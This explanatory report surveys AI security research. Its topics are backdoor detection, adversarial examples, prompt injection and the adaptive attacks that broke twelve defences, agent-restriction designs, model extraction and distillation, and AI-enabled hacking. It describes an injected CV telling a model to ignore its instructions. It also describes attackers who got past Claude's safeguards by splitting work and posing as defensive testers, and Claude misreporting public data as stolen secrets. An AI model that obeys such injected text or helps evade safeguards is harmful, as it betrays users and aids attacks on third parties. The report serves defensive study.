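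Trigger search examines the finished model. One method has the model generate a large amount of text in case it repeats a trigger it has memorised. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports that a scanner of this general type identified the trigger in a publicly released backdoored model. The scanner extracted nothing from two others, probably because their training had scored only the replies and so did not lead them to memorise the trigger. It also flagged none of 18 models that poisoning had made biased without any trigger. Broad triggers are also hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responded to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 generated texts was related to that trigger.

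Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers in a model's weights without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, but in none of 16 once the attacker had adapted to it. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), poisoning can install only triggers that a model can learn from examples, so a defender with comparable examples could in theory learn to recognise them too. Defenders seldom have those examples.

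Retraining on clean data often fails to remove a backdoor because the clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they do little to change the behaviour attached to it. This is also why the backdoor was easy to plant. Souly and colleagues did see a backdoor weaken slowly with more clean pretraining. However, when Boisvert and colleagues further trained an agent by rewarding it for completing tasks, its task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack's success fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%. Graf and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning worked better against a poison that made models favour one company over another. It left about 40% of the effect in their smallest model and under 15% in one with 709 million parameters. A developer who has found all the poison can remove it and train again from scratch, at the full cost of building the model.

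Because a backdoor may get past all of these defences, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect. Whatever the trigger, the agent still has to issue the harmful command, which a separate program can block or refer to a person. The detection system in *SilentCall* caught every malicious tool call in a test with 10,007 cases and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the harmless ones. Such checks can't help with a model whose only output is a label or an answer. If a drone's classifier labels a marked military vehicle a lorry, for example, there is no unusual command to block.

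## Inputs designed to deceive: adversarial examples and prompt injection

An attacker who can't influence a model's training can still choose what the finished model sees or reads. They can alter a picture slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it, or hide instructions for an agent in a web page or email it will read. These attacks don't change the model's weights, so checking the training data or the model file won't reveal them.

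### How many tiny changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. A picture reaches the model as a list of numbers, x, which give the brightness of each pixel. If f(x) is the model's label for the picture, the attacker looks for a list of changes, d, such that

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), where no entry of d is larger than e in either direction.

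Researchers limit the change to a picture with a bound, e, so small that a person would give the original and altered pictures the same label, so any change in the model's answer is a mistake. In a common test with small colour pictures, e is 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to white.

A linear classifier shows how such small changes can matter. Like the toy spam filter, it multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one looks at a picture of 10,000 pixels and calls it a lorry if the total is above zero. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and this picture scores 0.8. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but there are 10,000 of them:

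10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

The score falls from 0.8 to −0.2, and the classifier no longer calls the picture a lorry.

Random changes of the same size would have little effect, because about half would raise the score and half would lower it. They would typically shift the total by √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth as much. A model can therefore classify a grainy photograph correctly but misclassify a cleaner-looking one in which all the changes push the score the same way.

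*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that an attacker who can change each input to a linear model by at most e can shift the model's score by up to e × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each change stays the same.

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can calculate whether brightening a given pixel in a particular picture would increase or reduce the network's error. Developers make almost the same calculation during training. Goodfellow and colleagues made this calculation once for each image in a set of handwritten digits, then shifted pixels by up to a quarter of the brightness range in the direction that increased the error. The network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, which often fooled other networks too.

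Researchers still disagree about how well the linear explanation fits deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its main assumption, that a network behaves almost linearly close to a given picture, and found that the networks were less linear in the attacker's direction than in a random one. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes another explanation, that models rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help tell categories apart but that a small change can erase or imitate. Researchers have trained a classifier on only adversarial examples, which suggests that the tiny changes carry real information about the categories. If so, the model is using its data efficiently, and the problem arises because people use different patterns.

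### Adversarial training and its cost

In adversarial training, developers attack the model while they train it. At each step, an algorithm searches for the change d that does the most damage within the bound, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered picture. If L is the error and w the weights, training looks for

min over w of the average of [ max over d of L(w, x + d, y) ]

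where y is the correct label. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%.

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee protection, because the search may miss the most damaging change. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, and found that earlier tests had overrated most of them by more than ten percentage points. Training against one kind of change may also give little protection against others. When another group tried nine kinds of attack at various strengths on 16 models, accuracy against the worst attacks was lower than random guessing would achieve.

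The model also becomes less accurate on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models, the newest from 2024, with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the most robust model labelled 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack with e at 8/255. The best ordinary model labelled 99.5% of the unaltered pictures correctly, so the robust one made about 13 times as many mistakes on them. Some of that difference comes from the models' designs. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, a harder test with 1,000 categories.

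*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for ImageNet. The best of its four models trained to resist adversarial changes labelled 79.7% of unaltered pictures correctly. Under AutoAttack, with e at only 4/255, this fell to 62.3%, a loss of more than a fifth of the model's correct answers.

Reznik and colleagues also tested whether robust models classify pictures as people do. They generated 1,008 pictures to which two of the four models confidently assigned different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each model matched people's choices about half the time, largely because one of the two models had to be wrong on every picture. In a better test, 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the pictures matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people agreed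 with each other 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training evidently makes a model's answers more stable without giving it human judgement about what is in the picture.

### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no change within the bound can alter the model's answer, so it covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. For the linear classifier above, the proof is short. The 10,000 weights have a combined size of 100, so changes of at most e can shift the score by at most 100 × e. The picture scored 0.8, so no attack can flip the answer while e is below 0.008.

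Deep networks need more elaborate methods. One is to calculate the highest and lowest value that each unit could take, layer by layer. These ranges are usually too wide, so the method often fails to certify pictures that are in fact safe. Another method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. If a share p of the copies receive that label, no change smaller than

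R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With σ at 0.25 and p at 0.9, R is about 0.32. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so a change of that size, spread evenly, would alter each number by about 0.006, less than a fifth of 8/255.

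A developer can get a larger guarantee by adding more noise, but the noise hides detail, so the model gets more pictures wrong. The model also has to run many times for each picture. Because p is an estimate from a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Adversarial training and certificates cover only changes within the chosen bound. A bright sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a certificate for tiny changes to every pixel doesn't apply. Weapons that find targets by camera have the same weakness, because an enemy can repaint or cover an object and has no reason to keep the change small.

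### How prompt injection differs from a jailbreak

Attacks on language models have no natural bound like e, since an attacker can write whole paragraphs. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model will read, like the line of text in the office assistant's email. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text to their CV, telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve them for interview.

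Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in who attacks whom. Here the attacker is the candidate, an outsider, and the victim is the recruiter, a user who has used the system properly. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, and the victim is often somebody else. Even a careful user can't prevent a prompt injection just by behaving well. The attacker also doesn't need to pick a victim. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it.

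Attackers already use the technique outside laboratories. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

Databases once had a similar weakness. Suppose a website asks for a customer's name and pastes it into a database command that finds the customer's record. An attacker can type text that ends the command early and adds a new one, such as an order to reveal everybody's records, and the database runs both. Programmers largely fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command with a blank space in it and supply the name separately. The database then treats whatever the attacker types only as a name to look up. According to David C, these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare.

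Language models have no equivalent of the blank space, because they receive instructions and outside material as a single text. Developers can put markers around the CV and train the model to disregard instructions inside them, but the markers are also just tokens, and training makes the right response more likely without guaranteeing it. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, unlike its database counterpart. His argument applies to current models, since a future model with a different internal design might keep instructions and data apart.

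### What happened when attackers adapted

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, used adaptive attacks to test 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success rate after attackers adapted |
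|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt, such as markers around outside text or a repeat of the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% to 100% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, over 90% for the others |
| A hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

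The earlier tests had made the defenses look much stronger than they were. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Detectors performed poorly because many successful injections looked like ordinary workplace notes, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text.

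More than 500 people also took part in an online contest to break the defences. On a selected group of tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while in each case at least one person succeeded. An automated test of a language model may therefore miss attacks that a patient person would find. With image classifiers, by contrast, simple programs find adversarial examples far better than people do.

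The attackers behind these rates had large amounts of computing power, and the automated attack on the detectors could see each detector's confidence score. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker attacker who saw only how often an injection worked and had six rounds to improve it. Against PIGuard, this attacker raised the success rate from zero to 28.0% on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, and to 4.6% on one using Gemini 2.5 Flash. PIGuard therefore offers some protection against attackers with limited means, though less than the original rate of zero suggested.

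Newer models resist known attacks much better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) compared results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that gives the attacker 15 tries. Attackers' success rate was 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, the benchmark included new scenarios and attacks, and Anthropic reported a rate of 4.8% for Opus 5, up from 2.0%, and 1.0% for the newer Fable 5.1.

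Anthropic also published results from an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models. The attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 scenarios, though only 9.26% of all attempts succeeded. When detectors inspected incoming text, it succeeded in 18 scenarios and on 2.05% of attempts. Real attackers seldom know the exact task or get 200 unnoticed attempts, so the test favours the attacker in that respect. However, an attacker trained against Fable 5.1 itself might have done better.

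Combining a resistant model with outside checks has produced the best results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 web-browsing scenarios when one program scanned incoming text and another blocked dangerous actions. Without these programs, the success rate was 3.7%. Even if the 129 scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, a true success rate of about 2% could still produce no successes among them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, similarly argues that 6,000 failed attempts in a test couldn't rule out success by a more sophisticated attacker. He advises against using a model where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

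### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

None of the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* used ordinary code to restrict the agent's actions. Such restrictions are the main response from system designers, who try to limit the consequences because they assume that an attacker will sometimes deceive the model. David C recommends that while a model is processing text from some person, it should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant could not send files or make payments while reading email from strangers.

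CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, allows the agent to do more. Suppose a user asks it to send the minutes of Tuesday's meeting to Anna. The model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the minutes, looks up Anna's address and sends the message. Conventional software then runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. If the minutes contain a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox, it can't add a step to the finished program. The software can also refuse to send anything to an address that came from an untrusted document.

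*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compared five designs of this type on AgentDojo, using 15 open-weight models, most of them small. The last row shows their own design.

| Design | What restricts the agent | Tasks completed when not under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Nothing | 59.4% | 16.66% |
| Progent | A list of permissions that the model writes and updates | 43.8% | 4.85% |
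| IPIGuard | A plan of tool calls made in advance | 40.1% | 3.12% |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence and a checklist of permitted values | 35.7% | 1.54% |
| CaMeL | A program written in advance, with tracking of data | 24.9% | 0.14% |
| CapLite | Actions chosen in advance, with key details taken only from the user's request | 28.1% | 0% |

The two safest designs failed more than half of the tasks that the undefended agent could complete. This was partly because the small models were weak. On one of them, CaMeL failed to get a working program 68% of the time, and CapLite's plans often left out a necessary step. The restrictions themselves also caused some of the failures. If a user asks CapLite to pay a bill without naming the payee, it has to stop and ask, because it won't take a payee from a file that an attacker may have written. The test counted every such question as a failure, though a real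 user could have answered it.

CapLite's result of zero successful attacks is more trustworthy than the same result from a detector, because ordinary code enforces the limits regardless of the injected text. CapLite also withstood attacks that Xu and colleagues designed specifically against it. The guarantee covers only actions and their key details, so an injection can still change the text of a message the user asked for or put a false statement in the agent's final answer.

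In some other tests, restrictions interfered less with ordinary tasks. Ma and colleagues tested defences on commercial models against attackers who adapted. Progent and another design, ROPE, lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by at most seven percentage points, while DRIFT cut it from 70.2% to 45.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. *SPILLWAY* (2026) reports a design that stopped every attack in its tests and kept 97% of the undefended agent's usefulness.

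These results may not carry over to agents that work through a command line, where one tool can read, change or delete almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-like control to this setting and found that neither clearly reduced successful attacks. Progent also cut the agent's usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models where this was measured. Different adaptations might work better, but a list of permitted tools offers little protection if it has to include the command line.

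Better engineering may not remove the risk created by vague requests. Ma and colleagues sorted user requests by how much they let outside material decide what the agent does. With no defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the decision to a document, such as by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds of request. An attacker who can edit the list only has to add an item that looks like the others, which leaves nothing unusual for a detector to find. The defences Progent and DRIFT usually stopped these attacks by letting the agent read the list but not act on it, which also prevents the agent from doing the user's own items.

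## Theft and copying of models

Some attackers want the model itself, so that they can use it without supervision or build a rival product. The phrase "model theft" can refer to three methods. Attackers can copy the weights from the developer's computers. They can also send the model chosen inputs and calculate its weights from the answers, which researchers call extraction. Or they can collect many answers and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation.

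| Method | What the thief needs | What the thief ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Access to the file of weights | The full model |
| Extraction | Answers to chosen inputs | All the weights of a very simple model, or a small part of a large one |
| Distillation | Many answers, and a model of their own to train | A different model with some of the original's abilities |

The weights are the most valuable part of a model to steal, because the copy works as well as the original and the thief can train away its refusals. The thief still needs enough specialised chips to run it.

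A thief gets much less from a stolen password or access key than from a copy of a model's weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog ai.rud.is, describes how contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key to several Claude models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, and had access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done if the weights had been copied.

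### Calculating the weights from the answers

The toy spam filter from the background section, with its threshold of 2.5, shows how extraction works. Suppose it also reports how far each message is above or below that threshold. With n words, the reported score is

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it isn't, wᵢ is the word's weight, and b is the threshold with a minus sign. A spammer who knows the four words but none of the numbers can send an empty message, then one message for each word.

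| Message | Reported score | What the spammer works out |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | −2.5 | b = −2.5 |
| free | −1.0 | −1.0 + 2.5 = 1.5 |
| prize | −0.5 | −0.5 + 2.5 = 2.0 |
| meeting | −3.7 | −3.7 + 2.5 = −1.2 |
| Tuesday | −3.4 | −3.4 + 2.5 = −0.9 |

Five well-chosen answers are enough to recover the whole filter exactly. A linear model with n inputs has n + 1 unknown numbers, and each answer supplies one equation, so recovering the model takes at least n + 1 answers. If the filter reports only "blocked" or "delivered", the spammer needs more messages and can learn only the relative sizes of the weights, which are still enough to get spam through. The actual sizes can't be recovered because doubling every weight and the threshold wouldn't change any verdict.

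Large models are much harder to extract, partly because of their size. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each contains 16 trillion bits. If it chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, one token can reveal at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. An attacker would therefore need roughly a trillion tokens of answers even if each one revealed as much as possible, and most reveal far less because they are predictable. The model's layers also make its output depend on the weights in a complicated way, so the attacker can't recover them by solving a set of linear equations. Even unlimited answers would not identify the exact weights, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, produces a different file that gives the same answers.

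*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can extract the last layer of a commercial language model from its outputs. This layer turns a list of h numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Since h is much smaller than the vocabulary, every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same h lists. An attacker who collects more than h lists of scores can find h by counting how many are independent, then reconstruct the layer up to a change of coordinates. The attack recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, with h equal to 1,024 and 2,048, for under $20. The paper estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. The attack didn't recover the earlier layers, and the last layer can't answer questions without them.

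### Training a copy on the answers

Distillation avoids this problem because the copier doesn't need the original weights. They collect prompts and the model's replies, then fine-tune their own model to produce similar replies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. But the company objects to distillation by competitors who use false accounts to get around its terms and regional restrictions.

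The most valuable replies to copiers are those that include the model's reasoning. A student model trained on that reasoning can learn the method for solving a hard problem, which is harder to learn from the final answer alone. Anthropic therefore shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning, and copiers look for ways to obtain the full version.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, accuses seven Chinese companies of covert distillation since February and gives the scale of the alleged distillation for five of them.

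| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

According to Anthropic, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning, and used the results to help train its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second group.

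Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' and kept exchanges for training. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance-camera data about a single person and so unknowingly sent it to an American company. The other two companies relied on middlemen. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models.

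These attributions and counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The US government supports the general accusation. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* mentions an advisory, issued the same week, in which the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese AI companies of systematic illegal distillation.

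Anthropic's figure for Alibaba has also changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported on an earlier letter that gave the figure as nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. The two periods only partly overlap, so both figures could be right. Traffic may have grown sharply over the summer, or Anthropic may have traced more of it to Alibaba.

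The number of exchanges does not reliably show how much a rival's model improved. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August risk report treats a distillation attack as successful only if the attacker gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the resulting model does measurably better on high-risk tasks such as hacking. Even Xiaomi's 400,000 exchanges would be 40 times that volume. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that fewer exchanges than these companies collected can produce significant gains in areas such as coding and reasoning. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the exchanges contain little about either subject.

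Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained to copy it. Some of them are separate programs and account checks that Anthropic runs, and a copier can leave refusals out of the training examples. But safeguards can make copying harder. Zhipu reportedly tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to models that its staff considered less protected.

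Whether distillation counts as theft is disputed. The developer still has its model, and the weights never leave its computers. Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model over the internet is not exporting it. In an article on the first distillation claims, Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its own training data, brought by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries.

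### How well developers protect their weights

Anthropic expects protecting model weights to become harder, partly because tighter controls on distillation could make stealing them more attractive, according to ai.rud.is. The usual scale for judging that protection comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer's defences could probably stop.

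| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The scale gives little detail on the precautions a data centre needs at the highest level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to set detailed requirements for that level.

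Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that use previously unknown software flaws. This level of protection is at most about SL3 on RAND's scale, which also covers insiders. ai.rud.is reports Anthropic's view that no leading AI developer can currently withstand such insiders or states. This is credible about Anthropic itself, since a company seldom gains by calling its own security inadequate, but Anthropic knows less about its competitors' security.

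Its protections include hardware security keys, a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, and a limit on how fast data can leave the network. The speed limit works because the file is so large. At one megabyte per second, copying out two terabytes of weights takes 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The speed limit doesn't protect secrets that fit into a short message.

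In October 2026 US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom they accuse of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room where executives discussed unpublished research and strategy. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found the recorder plugged into the back of a television about two days after it was installed. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit the engineer for an AI project. The engineer's lawyers declined to comment.

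OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data. According to Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, neither the company nor the FBI had found evidence of any leak at the time of the announcement. A recording could still have been valuable. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that knowledge of how to build better models is spread across documents, code and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can pass some of it on. A competitor with such knowledge would still have to train a model, but might need less time and computing power to match the original.

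Intruders took more from Anthropic the same month, though again no weights. Cathedral, a security start-up, set AI agents to look for weaknesses under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Cathedral failed for several days to break into Anthropic's own software, then got in through business software made by another company. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages between staff.

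The Chinese news site 凤凰网 adds in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) that some of the messages discussed advanced models. Anthropic said the intruders reached no weights, AI system code or customer conversations, and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the importance of the breach and breaking the programme's rules. Cathedral replied that it had minimised its access to data. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's draft report, thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

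The break-in is weak evidence about how secure the weights are, but it shows that an intruder can reach conversations about a company's models without breaching its best-defended software.

### Stolen software for a drone's vision

Theft of AI software can also help spread weapons. Anthropic describes an espionage group it calls GTG-20006 and links to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. The group used Claude to automate much of its work. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and targeted a military drone maker. It also stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system, which contains the code and tools engineers need to build products around the system. Anthropic doesn't name the kit's owner.

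The group then spent several days reverse-engineering the vision system and recovered its overall design, a list of its hardware parts and suppliers, and details of an unannounced product. The list may be as useful as the code to a state that wants to build a similar system, because it shows which components to buy and from whom.

Anthropic doesn't report that anyone has built a drone with the stolen material. Russia already had munitions that could track targets, such as the Lancet, but the theft could still save its engineers development work. They could also use the stolen software to test camouflage and decoys without building anything.

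## Does growing capability make AI systems easier to abuse?

A model that can find flaws in software can find them for a criminal as well as for the company that wrote the software. A common argument therefore holds that AI systems become easier to abuse as they improve. It has four premises:

1. A more capable system completes more harmful tasks.
2. It lowers the skill that an abuser needs.
3. Its resistance to abuse doesn't rise with its capability by itself.
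4. People give capable systems more access, so a compromise does more damage.

"Easier to abuse" can mean that abusers get past a system's safeguards more easily or that they achieve more once past them. Recent evidence strongly supports the claim that abusers achieve more with more capable models, but it is mixed on whether those models' safeguards are easier to get past.

### More capable models complete more harmful tasks

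Hacking offers the best measurements, because a program can check whether a break-in worked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has a set of hacking tasks and estimates how long an expert would need for each. It uses a model's results to calculate the length of task, measured in expert time, that the model can complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a figure of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

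In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. If the length doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year:

T = 8: 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8

T = 4.7: 2^2.55 ≈ 5.9

Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten security experts, found that AI offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

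The next two models AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted, but the test was too easy to show by how much. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also allows each model just 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length.

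AISI has therefore built harder tests called cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to break into. An early one, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. But that network was weakly defended, and its builders had planted a route for the attacker to find.

The newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for three OpenAI models. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

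| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range and had expected it to last much longer.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Monitoring may matter a great deal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every individual test of finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that the two models scored almost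 the same in tests of avoiding detection, at 52% and 51%.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, those with the strongest protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) seems to conflict with this finding, since it describes working attacks that the model built against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two evaluations may have used different targets and different standards for "hardened". On either account, leading models can now break into reasonably secure but unmonitored networks, which they couldn't do at the start of 2026.

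### How much skill an abuser still needs

Uplift is how much more someone achieves with AI than without it. Anthropic judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. A skilled group gains uplift if AI lets it attack thirty organisations instead of three. A beginner gains uplift if AI lets them break into a system for the first time, and only this second case shows that AI has lowered the skill required.

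Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a large increase in the scale of abuse. In September 2025 the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attacks succeeded in a few cases. The group chose the targets and built a framework that let Claude look for weaknesses, write code to exploit them, collect passwords and sort the stolen data by value. It got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless and telling Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm.

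Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per target. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret it had stolen, mistakes that a human hacker would probably have avoided.

This case is weak evidence that AI helps beginners. Anthropic is highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state, and the group's members knew enough to design the framework. AI saved them a great deal of labour, but they may already have had the skills they needed.

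Ten months later, Anthropic reported that every type of attacker it had investigated was working this way, including people acting alone. Anyone can now download a ready-made framework instead of designing one. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. With Claude's help, the activist developed an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, and used it on at least four sites. The activist's agents also took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from a separate platform for managing political campaigns.

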